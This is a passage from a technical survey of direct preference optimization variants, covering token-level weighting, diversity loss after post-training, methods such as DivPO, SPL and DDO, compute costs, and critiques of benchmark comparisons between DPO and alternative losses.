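With ArmoRM labels, Se-DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 47.4%, against 38.2% for DPO, so the gain is not explained by its answers being about 20% longer. The drop on MT-Bench is more worrying, since the untrained model scored 7.9. In the PairRM run, Se-DPO scored above 9 for writing but only 3.9 for mathematics, 4.5 for reasoning and 4.6 for coding.

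The DPO, SimPO and TGDPO results are identical to those in Zhu and colleagues' paper, so Zhao and colleagues probably copied them instead of training those models again. Small differences in set-up could account for part of the gain. Zhao and colleagues' own control, Static-Credit, computes the weights once and freezes them after the first 4% of training, when the implicit rewards are still close to zero. On a 3-billion-parameter model, it had a raw win rate of 30.1%, compared with 34.2% for Se-DPO. TGDPO, whose fixed weights come from a finished DPO run, reached 35.8% on the same model. The comparison between Static-Credit and Se-DPO therefore shows that very early weights are poor, but not that all fixed weights become outdated during training.

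Zhao and colleagues' interpretation of the weights also contradicts their own derivation. They give each token its own β and describe a large weight as a looser penalty for moving away from the reference model. But their reward formula multiplies a token's log-ratio by its β, so a large weight should mean a stricter penalty, which is how Huang and colleagues interpret theirs.

### Checking the weights against human judgement

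The evidence that these weights identify the tokens people care about is mostly anecdotal. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 assign rewards to individual tokens and found that about 36% of the tokens in chosen responses carried 80% of the reward. This supports the idea that few tokens matter, but the judge was a language model, and the test did not compare GPT-4's choices with SePO's. Liu and colleagues present visualisations in which the weights highlight key positions. Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest attention, many of which are words such as "True", "No" and "doesn't".

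Dutulescu and colleagues show weights for three rejected answers. In one answer, to a chemistry question, "acid" has a high weight where it is wrong and a low one where it is right. The first token of a mistake tends to have a higher weight than the tokens that complete it. None of these checks used human labels of which tokens matter.

Such labels would be useful, but agreement with them would not guarantee better training. For instance, people might mark a wrong final answer when the useful correction is to an earlier step. Comparing against uniform and random weights, as in the GAW-PO experiment, tests more directly whether the choice of tokens helps.

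### Step-level pairs for reasoning

For reasoning tasks, a coarser alternative to weighting tokens is to change the pairs. Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024, finds the first incorrect step in a wrong solution and contrasts a correct and an incorrect continuation of the steps before that error. As with "Ann has" in the apple example, the pushes on the shared beginning cancel, so the correct early steps are not penalised. Unlike SAPO's pairs, these have no shared text after the error.

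Dutulescu and colleagues note that someone has to locate the error, by hand or with a strong language model, and then sample new continuations. The label also covers a whole step, so plain DPO still lowers the probability of correct tokens in a rejected step. But the training signal comes from an identified mistake instead of an estimate of each token's importance. The model also learns from complete steps, which avoids the gaps that Yang and colleagues blame for SePO's weaker results in mathematics.

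## What happens to the diversity of outputs

Accuracy scores and win rates usually use one answer per prompt, so they don't show whether a model would give nearly the same answer every time. Sameness is a problem when people want ideas or stories, when a question has several defensible answers, and when a system samples many solutions to a hard problem and keeps the best. Preference training often makes a model's answers more alike, but the size of the effect depends on the data, the task and the measure.

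### Measuring diversity

Suppose someone asks two models three times each for something to do on Sunday.

| Model | Answers | Distinct words | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Take a walk", "Go for a stroll", "Stretch your legs" | 9 of 10 | 1 |
| Second | "Go for a walk", "Go for a swim", "Go for a drive" | 6 of 12 | 3 |

The first model varies its wording and the second varies its content. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) points out that wording can easily vary while the content stays the same, but a change in content almost always changes the wording too.

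The simplest measure of diversity is the share of words or phrases in a set of answers that are distinct. Longer texts repeat more words, so this measure favours short answers. Better versions divide the number of distinct phrases by the number expected by chance. Embedding distance reflects content more closely. A separate model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the measure is the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It is 0 for identical answers and near 1 for unrelated ones.

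The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of modes, or distinct kinds of answer. For $K$ answers, it takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the similarity matrix divided by $K$ and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

If 16 answers split evenly into two groups, identical within each group and unrelated between them, the score is 2.

Success in $k$ attempts, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Two models that are both right in half of their attempts can have different pass@16 scores. The score is nearly 100% for a model that solves every problem half the time, but 50% for one that always solves the same half of the problems.

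*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found little agreement between diversity measures based on wording and those based on content. It also warns against judging diversity without also judging quality, because a random set of sentences looks diverse on both kinds of measure.

A model's outputs can also be too diverse. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared models with people by dividing the probability that two of a model's answers coincide by the same probability for human answers. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On survey questions, three of four chat models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more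 than human programmers. SFT on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

### Why preference training narrows outputs

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the narrowing to the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model finds answers A and B equally likely and a share $p$ of people prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards differ by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The formula for the best policy then gives

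$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The policy matches people's preferences only at β = 1, but β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the best policy would answer A.

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

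Real training stops short of this ideal but moves towards it, turning a slight majority into a strong one and a strong majority into nearly all of the outputs.

The KL penalty is an odd thing to blame, though, because a larger β makes the policy less one-sided. With no penalty, the best policy would give only the answer with the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward and describes the penalty as merely opposing the collapse. This seems the better explanation. Slocum and colleagues' more useful point is that β sets both how sharply the policy favours higher rewards and how closely it follows the reference model. Raising β to keep variety therefore also keeps the reference model's faults.

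Equally good answers can disappear too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that when rewards are equal, both forward and reverse KL tend to produce a target distribution concentrated on few answers. This happens with reverse KL because equal rewards leave the reference model's odds unchanged, so an answer that starts out 99 times less likely than another stays 99 times less likely.

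Preference labels can add a further bias. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators favour answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers. A policy that fits such labels perfectly will lean towards conventional answers.

Amplifying the majority preference improves the model when the minority labels are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH data, and that much of this disagreement may be noise.

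### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, April 2026) measured diversity after each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. It compared 13 checkpoints: the base model, three stages of the Think line (which reasons before answering), three stages of the Instruct line (which answers directly), and six RL-Zero models that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Every model answered each prompt 16 times with the same sampling settings. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. For the Think models, the paper removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

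The table shows changes in average embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

DPO was not the main source of diversity loss in either line, and its effect varied by task. In the Instruct line, it cut the distance between summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.223 to 0.075, but raised the distance between answers to GSM8K's word problems from 0.105 to 0.141. In the Think line, it slightly raised diversity on two mathematics tasks and one coding task.

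The outputs lost diversity in content but not in wording. Across all tasks, the effective number of modes fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On story prompts, the Think line's score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Anyone who counted only phrases would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

Quality rose at the same time. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, stories from the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. They also solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think.

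Karouzos and colleagues link the difference between the lines to the SFT data. Think's SFT data had about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, and Instruct's had about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. But the design can't show that the data caused the difference, because the lines also differ in starting point, amount of training and preference pairs. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and further training restored some of it. Instruct's preference data added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

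The small loss of diversity during DPO in the Think line is similarly hard to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that SFT had left little diversity for DPO to remove. But DPO removed about a tenth of what remained in Think and more than a third in Instruct, so Think's lower starting diversity explains the gap only if diversity has a minimum that Think had nearly reached. Training both SFT models on both sets of preference pairs would separate the effect of the pairs from that of the starting model.

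The study also tested whether the Think models' answers would vary more without reasoning first. Karouzos and colleagues report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their per-task results do not support this for summaries. When summarising forum posts, the final model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Summary quality dropped sharply on at least one of the three summarisation tasks, so some of the added variety may come from poor answers. On most other tasks, diversity barely changed.

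They conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the problem on their own, but prompting may do more than this suggests. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model for a range of responses with their probabilities, as restoring diversity without retraining.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives

Suppose a base model solves a problem in eight of 16 attempts and fails in a different way in each of the other eight. If training makes every attempt correct, diversity falls even though no useful answer has been lost. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance both among all answers and among only the correct ones. Any drop among the correct answers is a real loss of alternatives.

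That part was 83% on IFEval's instruction-following prompts and 57% to 64% in mathematics. On the coding benchmarks, it was 38% for MBPP and below 10% for HumanEval. The absolute loss can still be small. The base model's correct answers had only about 1.7 effective modes, and the final Think and Instruct models' correct answers had 1.3 to 1.6 on most of these tasks.

Losing diversity matters most when a system samples several answers to the same question. Voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, raised GSM8K accuracy by 24 points for the base model and by 0.4 for Think. Much of that difference is a ceiling effect, because Think started at 93% and could gain at most seven points. Comparing models with equal accuracy avoids this effect. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning both scored about 49%, but the RL-Zero model had twice the diversity among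 its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained seven.

The two main lines, Think and Instruct, show the same trade-off on HumanEval. Think solved 87.7% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.2% for Instruct, but Instruct solved 98.2% within 16 attempts, compared with 95.7% for Think.

### Preferring rarer good answers: DivPO

The usual pair, the best sample against the worst, takes no account of how common either response is. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed the choice of pairs and kept the DPO loss. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

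1. Sample many responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Form two groups, one with rewards near the top of the range and one with rewards near the bottom. A setting ρ determines how near. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the groups are those above 7 and those below 3.
3. Choose the most unusual response in the top group and reject the most typical one in the bottom group. "Unusual" can mean a low probability under the model, rare words, or the verdict of another language model.
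4. Train on the pair with DPO.

Rejecting a typical response should also cause less of the squeezing that Ren and Sutherland describe, because this squeezing is worst when the rejected response is improbable.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated random personas, each with a first name, a city and an occupation. Before training, more than 10% of the personas were named Astrid. The table shows the share of attributes that were unique among 10,000 samples, and quality as scored by a reward model not used in training. Both DivPO rows use word frequency.

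| Method | Unique attributes | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.1% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 0.142 |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 0.141 |

The 45.6% gain in the abstract is the percentage-point difference between the last two rows. Online DivPO produced more than six times as many distinct attributes as online DPO.

In a second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their reward was 6.4% lower. Here the same reward model selected the training pairs and graded the results, so the small drop in reward is weaker evidence about quality.

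When the original Llama model turned these word lists into full stories, the advantage shrank. DivPO's stories had 15% more unique words than DPO's and a 2% lower reward. At ρ = 50%, they had 30% more unique words and a 7% lower reward. These figures measure only variety in wording, so the stories' plots may have varied less.

### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues' own remedy splits the penalty. Reverse KL is the difference between two quantities:

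$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the policy writes things that the reference model finds unlikely. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) keeps β for the first and gives the second its own weight α. With $\delta$ again the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss becomes

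$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPL}} = -\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,\delta_\theta - \beta\,\delta_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In SPL, setting α equal to β gives plain DPO. For other values of α, the best policy is DPO's best policy with every response's probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. If DPO would split two answers 99 to 1, setting α to twice β makes the split about 91 to 9. Raising the sampling temperature has a similar effect, but it acts on one token at a time, so odd tokens can accumulate until the text is nonsense. SPL rescales the probabilities of whole responses and keeps their ranking the same.

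Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's HH data and paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it also beat every other sampling method they tried. Quality still fell as α rose.

In mathematics, the benefit of SPL depended on the difficulty of the problem. On the hardest GSM8K problems, SPL solved 10% more than plain DPO within 128 attempts and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. On easy and medium problems, plain DPO did best, and a higher α lowered accuracy on the first attempt.

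SPL matches the population's preferences only at α = 1, but Slocum and colleagues got their best results with α well below 1. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, an 80% majority still receives 99.9% of the probability. The settings that preserve quality therefore leave most of the amplification in place. Changing α also requires retraining, whereas sampling temperature can change with every request.

### Pairs that end in a tie

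Most DPO datasets omit pairs of equally good responses, so the model never learns from examples where two answers deserve similar treatment. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that assign a probability to ties. In one of these, the Rao-Kupper model, the chosen response wins with probability $\sigma(m-\log\nu)$, where $m$ is the margin. At ν = 3, a margin of zero gives a 50% chance of a tie and a 25% chance of a win for each response. A margin of 2 gives the chosen response a 71% chance of winning and the rejected response a 4% chance, with a 25% chance of a tie. For pairs labelled as ties, the loss pushes the margin towards zero, which keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses.

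In translation experiments, DPO trained only on clear preferences heavily favoured one of two similarly good translations, more or less at random. At β = 0.1, its margins on these near-equal pairs averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. Rao-Kupper training with ties cut the standard deviation to 1.3.

Adding tied pairs to plain DPO made translations and summaries worse. The tie-aware losses avoided this and reached about the same quality as DPO trained on clear pairs, with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. Chen and colleagues did not measure the diversity of outputs, and a model can lose some of the reference model's answers and still have a small reverse KL.

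### Several successful routes for agents

An agent that knows only one way to finish a task has no fallback when something blocks it. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a method, DDO, that trains agents on several successful routes from the same situation. DDO changes both the data and the loss.

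DDO collects data by returning to an intermediate step of a successful run, where a larger expert model tries different actions. The expert continues from each action to the end of the run, and DDO records whether it succeeded. When a pair contains one success and one failure, the loss treats it as DPO would. When both actions succeeded, the loss sets a target ratio between them instead of picking a winner. The target is computed by taking the square roots of the reference model's probabilities and rescaling them. If the reference model splits two successful actions 90 to 10, the target is 75 to 25, so the loss raises the rarer action's share to 25% but no further.

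Ko and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two sets of text-based puzzles and a simulated web shop. Coverage in the table is the number of distinct successful routes divided by the number of attempts. All the preference methods used the same collected data.

| Method | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DivPO, by frequency | 0.67 | 0.32 |
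| DivPO, by probability | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Rao-Kupper | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Tie-aware DPO, Davidson | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 |

DDO was the only preference method to exceed the SFT model's coverage. Neither DivPO nor the tie-aware losses improved much on DPO, so their benefits in stories and translation did not carry over to these tasks.

Coverage rises with the success rate, because failed attempts count as zero. Dividing coverage by success gives roughly 0.53 distinct routes per success for DDO, 0.55 for the SFT model and 0.46 for DPO. DDO succeeded more often than the SFT model, and by this rough measure its successful routes were about as varied.

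A higher sampling temperature recovered most of the coverage more easily. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased DPO's coverage from 0.31 to 0.39 and lowered its success rate only from 0.68 to 0.67. DDO's clearest advantage is therefore its higher success rate. DDO also recovered somewhat better from disruption. When Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful run on one puzzle set, the DDO model still finished 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO.

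DDO needs an environment that can return exactly to an earlier state, which rules out most real-world tasks with lasting side effects. Its results also depend on the expert. Replacing the 122-billion-parameter expert with a 35-billion-parameter one lowered success on the same puzzles from 0.92 to 0.87 and coverage from 0.52 to 0.48, slightly below the SFT model's 0.49.

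## Testing whether a variant beats plain DPO

Almost every method described so far beat plain DPO in experiments run by the people who proposed it. Those experiments differ in models, data, tuning and judges. Some of the methods also use several times as much computation as DPO, so a fair comparison has to account for computation as well as performance.

### The cost of a preference pair

One unit of compute here is one forward pass over one response by a model the size of the policy. Computing gradients takes roughly two more units, so training on a response takes about three. For each pair, plain DPO uses six units on the policy and two on the reference model. Storing the reference model's log-probabilities reduces later epochs to six units per pair. The table shows how much compute other steps add if every model is the same size as the policy.

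| Step | Extra units per pair |
|---|---|
| Scoring both responses with a reward model, as a filter | 2, once |
| Writing and scoring a new answer in fDPO | 2 per epoch |
| Running two contrasting models to get token weights | 4, once |
| Training those two models with DPO beforehand | 12, once |
| Sampling and scoring n responses | 2n |

With one epoch of training, a filter uses two units of compute per pair and saves eight for each pair it removes, so it saves as much as it uses when it discards a quarter of the data. fDPO uses more compute because it also has to train its reward model.

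TIS-DPO with two DPO-trained contrasting models takes 24 units of compute, three times as much as plain DPO. SePO avoids most of the extra compute by using a small model to choose which tokens a larger one trains on. Sampling and scoring five responses adds ten units, and 400 responses add 800, a hundred times the compute of plain DPO. The difference in time is larger still, because a model writes one token at a time but can process an existing response in parallel.

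Dropping the reference model saves at most a quarter of the computation. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less run time and 10% less GPU memory for SimPO than for a standard DPO implementation. Run times also depend on the software. In Li's study, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes with DPO and 26 with IPO, although the two losses require the same forward and backward passes. At 7 billion parameters, IPO was slightly faster.

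Tuning can take more compute than most of these additions. Testing six values of β at each of four learning rates takes 24 training runs, and a variant with an extra setting needs more.

### Twenty losses in one set-up

In March 2026, Li compared DPO with 19 other losses, using the same code, data and starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model trained on preference pairs made from its own answers to GSM8K problems, and Li measured its accuracy on 1,319 held-out problems. Each loss was run with five different seeds. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations across runs.

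| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% ± 0.6 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% ± 1.8 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% ± 0.8 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% ± 1.6 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| KTO | 50.5% ± 2.1 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| Hinge loss | 49.9% ± 2.4 | +0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.8% ± 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% ± 2.1 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

If all 20 losses were equally good, about one of the 19 comparisons would still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and gives a threshold of 0.0026. Only SimPO's p-value fell below it, and SimPO was worse than DPO. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and puts the effect of the loss function at about one percentage point, compared with about 50 points for model size.

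### Why the null result is weak

Five runs per loss are too few to detect a modest improvement. If a variant's results vary as much as DPO's did, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, its average has to be about 6.2 points higher than DPO's to pass the corrected threshold. Its true advantage has to be almost 8 points for it to have an 80% chance of passing.

Li states that the design has 80% power to detect effects of one point or more, and equates one point with 0.8 standard deviations. But with five runs per loss, the power to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is only about 20% without the correction and 2% with it. The data are compatible with a useful gain, since a 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead over DPO, before correction, runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The estimate of one point for the effect of the loss function therefore doesn't follow from these results.

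A seeding bug makes the statistics harder to trust. The code that shuffled the training data used the same default seed in every run, and for 12 of the 20 loss functions, the final training loss was identical under all five seeds. If the runs themselves were identical, each function's five runs count as only one. But all 20 functions have standard deviations of at least 0.6 points in accuracy, and identical models that always choose the most likely token should not differ in accuracy. The source of that variation is unclear.

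Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO scored 48.2% to 49.6%, and IPO scored 52.0% to 52.5%, so every IPO run beat every DPO run by at least 2.4 points. Three runs per method are still few, but this gap (p-value about 0.01) is better evidence of a real difference than the original comparison.

Li also seems to have used the same learning rate and β for every loss. Li writes that each variant used its published default settings, but lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. This β is far below the range recommended for SimPO, so SimPO's poor result may be weak evidence against the loss itself.

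Another possible explanation is that the leading variants gained by making DPO more like imitation, which happened to work well on this task. Among the leading variants, ORPO contains an SFT term, and DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO both resist a fall in the chosen response's probability. SFT on the dataset's own solutions reached 54.4%, slightly more than any of the 20 losses. These variants were grouped together only after seeing the results, so the explanation needs a separate test.

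The comparison covers only changes to the loss, so it doesn't test filtering, token weights or self-generated pairs. It also doesn't include fDPO, BPO, TDPO or SAPO.

### SimPO at 7 billion parameters

When Li repeated part of the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first instead of last. The result depends on whether the test uses strict matching, which accepts only answers in the expected format, or flexible matching, which accepts a number found anywhere in the text.

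| Method | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

SimPO leads by 26 of the 1,319 problems under strict matching but falls to fourth under flexible matching, four points behind DPO. Repeated runs gave identical scores, so each figure is effectively one run. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained with LoRA, unlike the smaller ones in the main comparison. Li found that LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but did not test full training at 7 billion.

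The choice of method made almost no difference outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a harder set of problems. Their averages on three general multiple-choice tests differed by less than half a point. Li infers that none of the methods harms general ability, but multiple-choice tests can miss damage to generated answers. Yuan's model lost 30 points on a simple labelling task while its accuracy at copying details hardly changed.

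### How much the settings matter

A poor choice of learning rate and β can lower a model's performance by more than DPO improves on SFT. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of the two settings and rated them on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into points. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination scored 295 points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below the SFT model.

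Settings that worked well for one model size or preference dataset did not reliably work well for another. The ranking of nine shared combinations was similar for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, but tended to reverse for the larger models. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best combination for one dataset was the worst of the nine for another. Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

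A variant can appear far better than plain DPO simply because the baseline uses an unsuitable β. In *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026), plain DPO on Llama-3-8B had a length-corrected win rate of 19.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with β at 0.01, but only 8.7% with β at 0.1. That difference is three times as large as the gain from the paper's own variant, which adjusts β during training to stop the gradient weight from fading and reached 22.7%.

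An unsuitable β can also damage a model's output. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used β = 0.05 for most of its DPO runs, but with one set of preferences, a 70-billion-parameter model began to count upwards or repeat itself at the end of its answers. The paper had to raise β to 0.2 to avoid this.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss before comparing it with the others. For most losses, they tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates, and the whole study took 651 GPU-days. They divided eight losses into pairwise and pointwise types. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately.

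The table shows their results for a chat model on Arena-Hard, their average results for a larger model on six mathematics tests, and the best β in each case.

| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | Best β | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% | 0.003 | 32.8% | 0.05 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% | 0.001 | 32.3% | 0.005 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% | 1 | 31.5% | 20 |
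| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% | 0.5 | 32.8% | 0.005 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% | 0.003 | 30.8% | 0.0005 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% | 0.0003 | 30.8% | 0.0001 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% | 0.0003 | 31.0% | 0.00001 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% | 0.1 | 30.8% | 0.5 |

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one in both columns. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight losses, so a random ranking would put the four pairwise losses on top with probability 1 in 70, or 0.014. No pairwise loss clearly beat DPO. SimPO and ORPO were about two points ahead of it on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals extend roughly two points either way, and neither was ahead in mathematics.

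The best β varies so widely that comparing methods at one shared value can be unfair. On Llama, the best values range from 0.0003 to 1, and DPO's own best value differs by a factor of 17 between the two experiments. Tuning also removed most of SimPO's deficit. On Qwen2.5-7B, from the same model family that Li used, SimPO's best β was 20, which is 200 times Li's value. At that setting, SimPO trailed DPO by 1.3 points on the mathematics average and by 4.0 on GSM8K, compared with 11.5 points on GSM8K in Li's smaller model.

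The difference between the two types depended on the model and task. On summaries of forum posts, a 3-billion-parameter model won more than 90% of its comparisons when trained with any of seven of the eight losses, so there was little room for one of these to do much better than the others. On general instructions, that model's results were mixed.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use up model capacity that could have gone to learning harder comparisons. A pairwise loss treats scores of 3 and 2 the same as 0.5 and −0.5, because the difference is 1 in both cases. A pointwise loss pushes the rejected score of 2 below zero even though the ranking is already correct, and shifting the score takes capacity. They support this explanation with toy experiments on small networks and a statistical analysis of real data.

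A cleaner experiment kept the score the same and changed only the type of loss. With the score from AlphaPO, a relative of SimPO, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% on the larger Qwen model and the pointwise version 29.2%. With the forward KL score from f-DPO, the figures were 28.4% and 27.5%.

The comparison did not test Cal-DPO with targets that could hold the probabilities steady. In this study's version, the target log-ratios are ±1/(2β), so the best β on Llama gives targets of about ±1,700. No response's log-ratio gets near these targets, so the extra terms push one response up and the other down with nearly constant strength. Even the smallest targets in the Llama sweep were about ±167, compared with ±5 in the earlier example.

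The standard deviations for mathematics also appear to leave out an important source of variation, the differences between training runs. They cover four seeds, but the untrained model has standard deviations too, so they seem to measure only variation in sampled answers.

Other comparisons also give little reason to expect a consistent winner. When Meng and colleagues tuned the baselines for SimPO, they found many existing variants had no advantage over DPO. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found DPO more stable and effective than the alternatives it tested for imitating individual writing styles. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested DPO and several variants on 13 benchmarks and found improvements in mathematics but limited ones in complex reasoning.

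### When the judge changes

Arena-Hard scores depend on a language model that compares answers, and that model can become unavailable. OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 Turbo version used to judge the original SimPO results, so in October 2026 Qu and colleagues re-evaluated the models that Meng and colleagues had released, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They used both the original benchmark and a newer version with harder prompts and a stronger baseline model. CPO in the table is a loss that includes an SFT term and uses no reference model.

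| Model | Original benchmark, original judge | Original benchmark, GPT-4.1 | Newer benchmark, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3% | 26.4% | 9.2% |
| CPO | 5.8% | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| SimPO | 23.4% | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| DPO | 15.9% | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| R-DPO | 17.2% | 14.5% | 1.4% |
| IPO | 17.8% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| ORPO | 10.8% | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| KTO | 12.5% | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0% | 7.7% | 0.5% |

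Every preference-trained model beat the SFT model with the original judge, but all of them lost to it on both versions of the benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Taken at face value, the new scores mean that preference training made this model worse at answering difficult prompts.

On the original benchmark, the scores of seven of the eight preference-trained models changed by less than five points, while the SFT model gained 23 and CPO gained 17. A general change in strictness is unlikely to explain this, because it would have affected all the models. A preference for shorter answers is also unlikely, because CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's in the original study. GPT-4.1 may rate highly something that the SFT and CPO answers have in common, or the two evaluations may have used different prompt formats or generation settings. Having GPT-4.1 judge the answers from 2024, if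 they still exist, would distinguish between these explanations.

Scores from different judges are not comparable, so changing the judge means rescoring every baseline. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) rescored the starting models when it replaced the judges used in the SimPO study. Comparing its new scores with the published SFT results could have made a change of judge look like a gain from training.

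### A protocol for a fair test

The following procedure compares one variant with plain DPO:

1. Change one thing at a time. Both methods should start from the same model, and a new loss should train on the same pairs as DPO. To compare datasets, Djuhera and colleagues did the reverse and kept the DPO training procedure fixed.
2. Give both methods the same number of tuning runs, with a range of β that suits each loss. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, extend it.
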